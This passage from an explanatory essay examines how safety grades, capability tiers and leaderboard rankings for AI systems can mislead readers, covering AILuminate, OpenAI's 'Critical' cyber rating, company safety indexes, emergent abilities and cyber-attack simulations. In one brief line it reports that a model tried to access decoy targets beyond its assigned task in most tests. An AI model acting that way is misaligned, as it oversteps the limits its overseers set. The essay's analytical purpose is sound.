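Errors by the AI judges push systems towards the middle of the scale. The judges are more likely to flag an acceptable response than to miss a violating one. Suppose they wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses. A reference with a true rate of 1% will then score about 2%. A system with a true rate of 0.4% should get "Very Good", because its rate is 0.4 times the reference's, but it will score about 1.4%, or 0.7 times the reference's score, and get "Good". A system with a true rate of 3.5% should get "Poor" but will score about 4.5%, or 2.2 times the reference's score, and get "Fair". The reference has the same bias, but adding a similar amount to both scores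 moves their ratio closer to 1.

Readers may also take "Good" to mean safe. MLCommons defines it as a competitive level of safety for current chatbots and warns that a good result only means the test found no critical weakness. The test covers naive or moderately knowledgeable users, not expert attackers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades under normal use, but every model tested became less safe under prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. MLCommons' separate draft jailbreak benchmark measures this drop but doesn't name the models. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* advises against relying on AILuminate alone.

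Three systems that qualified for testing, including a preview of xAI's Grok-3, are missing from the results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. The providers may have expected mediocre grades, like the firms that stay out in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, but they may also have had other reasons. A missing system would therefore not necessarily have been graded "Poor".

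### "Critical" as a precaution

AI developers can use the same tier to report a model's measured ability, to trigger safeguards, or as a precaution when they can't rule out that the model has reached that level. In August and September 2026, OpenAI used "Critical" in all three ways for one model, GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to evaluate severe risks and decide which safeguards a model needs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Tarre (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI had classed earlier models as "High".

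On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. OpenAI still paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

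Someone who sees "Critical" in a headline may mistake a precaution for a finding. A precaution can make sense even when a model probably lacks the dangerous ability. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 20 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the model has the ability, safeguards are worthwhile when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 5%. A developer who applied this rule to 100 models, each with a 10% chance of having the ability, would protect all of them, although only about ten would have it.

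The phrase "cannot rule out" fits a probability of 6% as well as one of 90%. Developers could help by giving a rough probability or saying why they are uncertain. For example, a model may have done well on difficult tests, or the tests may have been too easy to show its limits. In Astra's case, OpenAI cited strong performance.

Precautionary ratings also make progress harder to judge. If a developer rates one model "High" as a precaution and then confirms that the next one reaches that level, the tier stays the same, although the second model may be much more capable. A rating can also rise because the tests have become too easy for the developer to rule out the higher tier.

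### "Critical" as a measured level

After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

This is a measured level only in a loose sense, because the threshold is a description in words and OpenAI had to judge whether the test results matched it. News reports also describe the threshold differently. In Help Net Security's version, a model is Critical if it finds unknown flaws in secure systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a model that also develops exploits for those flaws, which is harder.

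The "Critical" tier has no upper limit, so a much more capable successor to Astra would get the same rating. Only the underlying test results would show the difference.

A higher capability tier doesn't mean that a model behaves worse. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another set of tests, without the safeguards used in the released product, Sol tried to access decoy targets 56% of the time, while Astra kept to its assigned task.

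These results don't show that Astra is safer overall, because they come from OpenAI's own tests of particular behaviours, and a rarer failure can do more harm if the model is more capable. If misuse of Astra did more than about five times as much damage as misuse of Sol, the expected harm from each prohibited request would still be higher with Astra. A reader needs both the tier and the refusal rate, because they describe different parts of this comparison.

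### "Critical" as a trigger for safeguards

The August precaution already had practical consequences. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies, begun monitoring all its activity and required an alignment test before internal use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

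Astra's "Critical" tier describes the model's abilities. OpenAI judged separately whether its safeguards were good enough, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. Readers could easily miss this distinction and assume that a "Critical" model is too dangerous to release.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers commonly judge a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. They first ask whether the model has abilities that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. If it does, they ask whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or continue training it.

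The same word can belong to different stages of this process, so a "High" at OpenAI isn't comparable to a "High" at Meta. OpenAI applies "High" and "Critical" to a model's abilities. Meta's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, uses "Moderate", "High" and "Critical" for the risk that a model could enable a catastrophe if deployed as planned. Two models with equal abilities could therefore get different ratings at Meta if it planned to offer one through a closed service and let anyone download the other.

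The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, confirm that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A "Critical" rating under the new version may not mean the same as Astra's.

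Developers can also remove a cut-off. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

### Anthropic's numbers and words

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names its chemical and biological weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The numbers show which threshold is higher, but a model that reaches CB-2 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that reaches CB-1. Readers could easily misjudge how far apart the thresholds are, as many people did with the numbered tiers of risk matrices.

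Anthropic also uses words to rate misalignment risk, the risk that a model will pursue aims its developers or users did not intend. It rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the newer Opus 5.5. Readers can tell that the second rating is worse, but not how much worse. The estimated chance of serious harm could have grown tenfold, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or it could have barely changed if the two estimates were just on either side of a cut-off at 1 in 5,000. The rating could even have changed because the assessors were less certain about the newer model. Readers would need a probability range or the test results that led to the change to tell which explanation is right.

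### Letters and percentages for AI companies

Some reports grade companies rather than their models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts gave nine companies letter grades for their safety practices in six areas, such as governance and current harms. The institute converted the grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where A is 4.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0, then averaged them and turned each company's average back into a letter.

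The published letters are consistent with rounding each score down to the next grade. The table's last column shows the letter whose standard value is closest to the score.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Closest grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
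| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding to the closest grade would change six of the nine letters. The letters also don't always reflect how far apart the scores are. Alibaba Cloud and xAI have different grades though their scores differ by only 0.22 points, while xAI and Mistral both have an F though theirs differ by 0.32.

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If five experts had graded each area, raising two of their thirty grades by one step would have roughly closed that gap. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

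The letters also make trends hard to follow. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, DeepSeek fell from D to F, and both have the same downward arrow. If the previous edition also rounded down, OpenAI's score fell by between 0.02 and 0.42, while DeepSeek's fell by at least 0.53. Two new indicators may account for some of these changes.

The letter grades also don't always show which company is ahead. The institute reports that OpenAI leads in risk assessment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that area. The institute's summary gives numbers for the overall grades but only letters for the six areas.

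Stelling and colleagues instead used percentages to score the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, based largely on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 51%.

Five companies appear in both studies. The institute's grade for safety frameworks matches the percentages more closely than its overall grade does, because the experts who assessed this area used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their work.

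| Company | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Safety frameworks grade, Future of Life Institute | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

The framework grades fall one step at a time from Anthropic to Meta, so the gaps look fairly even. The percentages put Anthropic and OpenAI almost level, followed by a 12-point drop to the next company. Binning could explain this difference, but different people also did the scoring, and they assessed different documents. The percentages cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, while the 2026 index reflects a later version that weakened the company's commitment to pause development.

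The studies also disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind does better. Stelling and colleagues counted only written commitments in the frameworks. They found Meta more explicit about how its models might cause harm and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on wording that left it room for discretion. They note that other rankings also consider safety research and reports on individual models.

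These percentages are calculated from tiers, although they look more precise than letters. The researchers could give a framework only 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion, and they acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always clear. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one across that line would change the total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Averaging many coarse judgements gives a finer scale, but a one-point difference between totals still means little.

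The two formats also lead readers to different judgments. Many American readers would see 34% as a clear fail and C+ as a modest pass, although both are scores for the company that came first. Readers can't rely on either impression without knowing the standard used for scoring. Stelling and colleagues say that their benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

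### Standard tiers and numerical thresholds

Different companies' tiers would be easier to compare if they had the same cut-offs. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss a common standard. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for one that came from those discussions. It defines tiers by expected harm, with responses to each tier decided in advance. This forces companies to say how much risk they will accept before they have a model they want to release. Common tiers would also help governments judge the total risk from all companies, which can't be judged from any single company's framework.

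Caputo and colleagues prefer tiers with numerical limits, such as a given chance of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage. A capability threshold shows only that a model could help someone cause harm. A risk estimate also depends on who might use the model, how likely they are to succeed and how much the safeguards would help. If a safeguard cut the chance of a major cyberattack from 4% to 1% a year, a numerical estimate would show the benefit, but the model's capability tier would stay the same.

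They consider cybersecurity a good place to start because it has established methods for managing risk and systems for reporting incidents. Minor attacks will probably come before major ones and provide data for later estimates. But they acknowledge that some estimates have unacceptably large error bars. The severity of losing control of an AI system, for example, is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Damage to fundamental rights may not be measurable at all. In such cases they recommend tiers based on detailed scenarios, or tiers based on capabilities where even scenarios are impractical.

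Their proposal could still run into the problems with risk matrices. In one illustration, an 85% chance of relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% are both unacceptable. Both risks go from acceptable to unacceptable, although the minor one has grown by about 12% and the serious one fivefold. Multiplying before binning would work here too.

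The Frontier Model Forum also sees a benefit in more consistent practices, particularly in the choice of baseline. Developers can compare a new model's risks with a fixed baseline, such as the situation in 2023, or with a moving one, which is whatever is already available. A fixed baseline keeps tiers comparable over time, but it could hold back a careful company while competitors release models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the forum calls "risk creep". For example, if a developer may release any model that adds less than 1 percentage point to the annual chance of a disaster, ten models that each add 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would add about 9 points.

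AILuminate's reference also moves, but progress by other developers makes its test stricter. When a risk baseline moves, by contrast, each risky release can make the next one look more acceptable.

The forum is more cautious about numbers. Nuclear engineers can estimate risks from records of how often components have failed, but AI developers have little comparable history and often rely on expert opinion when they give numbers. As an industry group, the forum has an interest in keeping its members' options open, but independent researchers also acknowledge the shortage of data.

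Critics of AI companies' current frameworks want measurable limits. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and that thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a commitment if they can't tell when it applies.

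Stelling and colleagues suggest that when a measurable indicator of risk reaches a set level, the company's safeguards must also reach a measurable set level, and if they can't, the company should pause. Companies can apply this rule without a precise probability of catastrophe. For example, a company could commit to restrict a model that completes more than half of a set of cyberattack exercises until its safeguards block at least 99% of test attempts at misuse. Outsiders could check the figures, but the commitment would protect the public only if someone had good reason to think that those levels kept the risk acceptable.

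A test score can make a threshold measurable without measuring the risk itself. Caputo and colleagues warn that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and may miss dangers from a model with uneven abilities. A company could also set a precise cut-off too high to be useful, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores wouldn't detect this.

Weak data is a good reason to avoid a single precise estimate, but replacing the estimate with a tier doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Suppose experts put the annual chance of some disaster between 0.1% and 10%, and the tiers change at 1% and 5%. The range covers three tiers. If a report prints only the middle tier instead of the range, readers can't see that the experts disagree or that the evidence can't yet settle which tier is right.

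### Untested effects on readers

No published experiment appears to have compared how people judge AI systems when they see risk tiers, scores or both. The claim that AI tiers distort readers' judgements therefore rests on the cut-offs and on studies of other topics, whose results may not apply to AI reports. A safety engineer who reads a system card knows more about the subject than most people in the label experiments did, although expertise did not stop the 0.05 cut-off from distorting researchers' judgements of p-values near it.

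AILuminate would suit such an experiment because its cut-offs can move while a system's score stays the same. Participants could all see one system with a rate of 2.9% and a rival with 2.5%. With a reference rate of 2%, both would be "Good". With a reference rate of 1.9%, the limit for "Good" would be 2.85%, so the first system would be "Fair". Participants could rate how far apart the two systems seemed and how much more they would pay for the safer one. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the reference could hardly justify a large change in their answers.

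## Capability scores, milestones and leaderboard tiers

Even a capability score reported as an exact percentage can depend on binning. Many tests mark each task as a pass or a fail, so a model that gets 31 of a task's 32 steps right receives the same zero as a model that gets none right. This can mislead readers about how fast models are improving.

### How pass-or-fail scoring creates jumps

In 2022, researchers described "emergent abilities" in large language models. Small models lacked these abilities, which seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the suddenness often came from how the abilities were scored.

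Their argument uses a simple formula. If a task has *L* steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of how the others went, then:

chance of getting the whole task right = *p*^*L*

The table applies this to a task with 32 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 32 right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 28.8 | 3.4% |
| 0.93 | 29.8 | 9.8% |
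| 0.96 | 30.7 | 27.1% |
| 0.99 | 31.7 | 72.5% |

Accuracy per step rises by 3 points from each row to the next, but the chance of completing the task rises by 6, then 17, then 45 points. Someone who saw only the last column would think progress had suddenly sped up.

Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 tasks, so it will probably look unable to do them.

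Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The ability to do longer sums seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only completely correct answers, but it improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong characters in the same answers. With more test problems, they also found that even the smallest model got answers completely right more often than chance.

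"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of these claims came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those methods. The paper's stronger evidence is that the jumps in score disappeared when it rescored Google's LaMDA models with a continuous measure.

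The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue, but the formula's predictions roughly matched the results. Accuracy per step can also be misleading, because a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 looks modest but means the model makes a tenth as many errors. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that continuous measures can make progress more predictable, not that they are better in general.

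### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same collection of text and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each, models scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing, until their loss fell to about 2.2. Below that loss, their scores began to rise. Scores on a Chinese exam and two sets of maths problems began to rise at about the same loss.

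Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with two continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the four answers, improved before the loss reached 2.2. But a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at identifying the right answer. A model that picks an answer at random with complete confidence has an average score of 1.5, and it would score 0.75 if it instead gave each answer a probability of 25%. The models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until their loss fell below the threshold.

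In this study, scores started to improve suddenly but then rose gradually. So if three successive models have scored 25%, a reader can't assume that the next one will too.

Averages can also hide jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where models trained identically, except for random differences at the start, split into two separate groups. For example, suppose ten copies of a model are trained at each of three sizes, and two learn a skill at the smallest size, five at the middle size and eight at the largest. The average rises smoothly, although each copy either has the skill or lacks it.

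Researchers haven't settled how common real jumps are. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. A jump in a pass-or-fail score is therefore a reason to check a finer measure of the same results before concluding anything about the model.

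### The first model to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a 32-step test called "The Last Ones", which is similar to the task in the table. A model attacks a simulated company network, starting with reconnaissance and ending with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

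"First to finish" shows that a model can carry out every step of this attack without human help, which an average doesn't show, but it omits how often the model succeeds and how close other models came. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes three attempts that completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. When it failed, it typically got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did.

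But the average number of steps can't replace the completion rate, because a model that always gets stuck at step 17 averages 16 steps and has no chance of finishing. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would mean that Opus 4.6 passed each step about 95% of the time and had a 21% chance of finishing an attempt. Ten failures in a row would then happen only about 9% of the time. Opus 4.6 may have been unlucky, but it's more likely that some steps are much harder than others.

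In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI noted that capability can jump without a new model release, and readers who follow only model names would miss this jump.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The two results for The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence of improvement on their own. The newer version probably is better, though, because it also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier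 version had never done.

The news site The Decoder covered the May results under the headline *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. There were two simulations, and the model failed the second in more than half of its attempts.

Completion matters most when partial success is worth little. An attacker who needs control of the whole network gains much less from a model that always stops at step 31 than from one that sometimes finishes. If the attacker can try again, a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would give an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. If the company notices the first failed attack and responds, the chance would be closer to 30%.

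The average number of steps completed is more useful for judging how much a model could help an expert. A model that never finishes a task alone may still save an expert most of the work if the expert can get it past the one step where it usually fails.

Neither figure measures how the model would do against a well-defended company. AISI says its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. The results also depend on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so a higher one might have made another model the first to finish.

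### Success bars and time horizons

AISI and METR, a research nonprofit, also use pass-or-fail results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. They measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

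METR reports time horizons at a success rate of either 50% or 80%, and the choice makes a large difference. If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. The exact ratios differ between models, but a higher success rate always gives a shorter horizon.

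Readers who overlook the success threshold can easily misrank two models. A model with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes looks worse than one with a 50% horizon of an hour. But under the same assumption, the first model's 50% horizon would be about 93 minutes, so it is the better model.

The right success threshold depends on how serious a failure would be. A programmer who can quickly check a model's work and discard bad attempts may find the 50% horizon useful. Someone who leaves a model to work alone on an important task needs a much higher threshold, possibly above 80%.

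The choice of success threshold may matter less for judging trends. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every eight months at both the 50% and 80% thresholds. The two horizons grow at the same rate as long as one stays a constant multiple of the other. By February 2026, AISI had revised its 80% estimate to a doubling every 4.7 months. It calculated a similar 80% doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

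Time horizons stop being informative when a test becomes too easy. AISI had only six cyber tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Its horizon could be slightly longer than those tasks or many times longer. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests, partly to keep results comparable. It says that without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

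### Tiers that show an unresolved order

Leaderboards rank models by exact scores, which can make tiny differences look meaningful. Tiers can help by showing which differences are too small to trust.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULER, a method that produces such tiers. The paper applies it to SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems, using February 2026 results for 173 AI systems. The two leading systems each solved 396 problems and the third solved 394, so a slightly different set of problems could easily have put the third system first.

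RULER estimates how much the ranking depends on the choice of problems in four steps:

1. Draw 268 problems at random from the 500, allowing the same problem to come up more than once. Every system keeps its actual results on those problems.
2. Rank all the systems on this draw, then repeat the process 5,000 times.
3. Find each system's rank interval by leaving out the best 10% and the worst 10% of its ranks. The remaining interval covers at least 80% of the draws.
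4. Go down the original leaderboard and add each system to the current tier if there is at least one rank that its interval shares with the intervals of every system already in the tier. If there isn't, start a new tier.

The table shows the intervals for the first seven systems.

| Place on the leaderboard | Problems solved | 80% rank interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st and 2nd (tied) | 79.2% | 1 to 6 |
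| 3rd | 78.8% | 1 to 7 |
| 4th | 77.4% | 2 to 13 |
| 5th to 7th (tied) | 76.8% | 3 to 15 or 16 |

All seven intervals include ranks 3 to 6, so these systems share a tier. The top tier has 13 systems in total, and all of their intervals include rank 6.

Systems in the same tier may still differ in ability, but the test can't determine their order. Xu and colleagues illustrate this by simulating two models that solve 50% and 50.5% of problems in the long run. On a test of 500 problems, the worse model came first 43% of the time, so a tie would be a fair summary of such a test even though one model is better.

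The evidence can also favour some members of a tier over others. The first three systems on SWE-bench Verified took first place in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of draws, so a buyer could reasonably choose between them on price. The systems in 9th and 10th place are in the same tier, but their rank intervals ran from 5 to 21, so each finished in the top four in less than 10% of draws. A buyer who wants the best system has good reason to prefer one of the first three.

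Xu and colleagues recommend publishing these results alongside the original ranking. They also estimate that luck has inflated the top score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.9 percentage points. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, because the system that earned it was probably lucky as well as good. That benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. A new record is therefore another milestone that can exaggerate progress.

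### What changes the size of a tier

The number of systems in the top tier depends on how wide the intervals are. With intervals that cover 99% of the draws instead of 80%, the top tier of SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 to 29 systems. The scores are the same, but separating two systems now requires stronger evidence. Kline and colleagues make a similar choice when they grade employers, by deciding how much worse a wrong ranking is than a tie.

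Tiers also depend on the test. The table compares six of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top tier, 80% intervals | Top tier, 99% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 13 | 29 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 3 | 5 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 2 | 6 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 19 | 42 |
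| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

A large share of systems were in the top tier on the two tests with only 50 tasks. A company could truthfully advertise that its model was in the top tier of the airline test, but five of the seven models were in that tier. Readers need to know how many systems share a tier to judge whether a place in it is impressive.

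RULER's standard version treats the problems as independent, but the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the results from a project vary together, the top tier shrank to four systems. This more cautious assumption may have separated more systems, rather than fewer, because the check used all 500 problems, while the standard draws use 268 and are therefore noisier. Twelve projects are too few for a reliable estimate, and Xu and colleagues treat the result as a stress test.

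The method accounts only for chance variation in which tasks were chosen. It can't detect whether a model saw the answers during training, and it doesn't measure how much a model's results would change if it attempted the same tasks again.

### What separates systems at the edge of a tier

In RULER, a system starts a new tier if its interval doesn't overlap with that of at least one system in the tier above. Its interval may still overlap with those of all the others in that tier, so readers may be wrong to assume that the last system in one tier is clearly better than the first system in the next.

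In the top tier of SWE-bench Verified, the leaders' intervals end at rank 6, so the interval of the first system below the tier must start at rank 7 or further down. This separates it fairly well from the leaders, which must have ranked above it in at least 80% of draws. But the intervals of the systems in 9th and 10th place extend to rank 21 and almost certainly overlap with that of a system in about 14th place. The test results do not establish the order of those systems, although they are in different tiers.

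The 13th and 14th systems are therefore like the scores of 19 and 21 in the earlier example. Wang's experiments suggest that readers may exaggerate the difference between them because of the tier boundary. Printing each system's interval next to its tier would at least let readers check whether the intervals overlap.

Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by asking people to vote for the better of two answers, handles ties differently. As its creators described it in 2024, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals were entirely above its own. The table applies this rule and RULER's grouping rule to five invented models. To keep the example simple, it uses intervals for scores instead of ranks.

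| Model | Score | Interval | Tier under RULER's rule | Rank under Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 78 to 82 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 78 | 76 to 80 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 75 | 73 to 77 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 74 | 66 to 82 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 72 | 70 to 74 | 2 | 3 |

Both rules rank B ahead of C, although the intervals for B and C overlap. D has a wide interval, perhaps because few people have voted on it, and no model is clearly better than D. Chatbot Arena's rule therefore ranks D joint first, ahead of C, even though C has a higher score. RULER's rule follows the order of the scores, so it can't rank D ahead of C.

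Chatbot Arena's ranks are simpler to interpret, because a rank of 3 means that exactly two models are clearly better. But a model can have a rank of 1 either because it is very good or because there isn't enough evidence to show that it isn't. Leaderboards that use this rule should print the interval or the number of votes next to the rank, so that readers can tell A from D.
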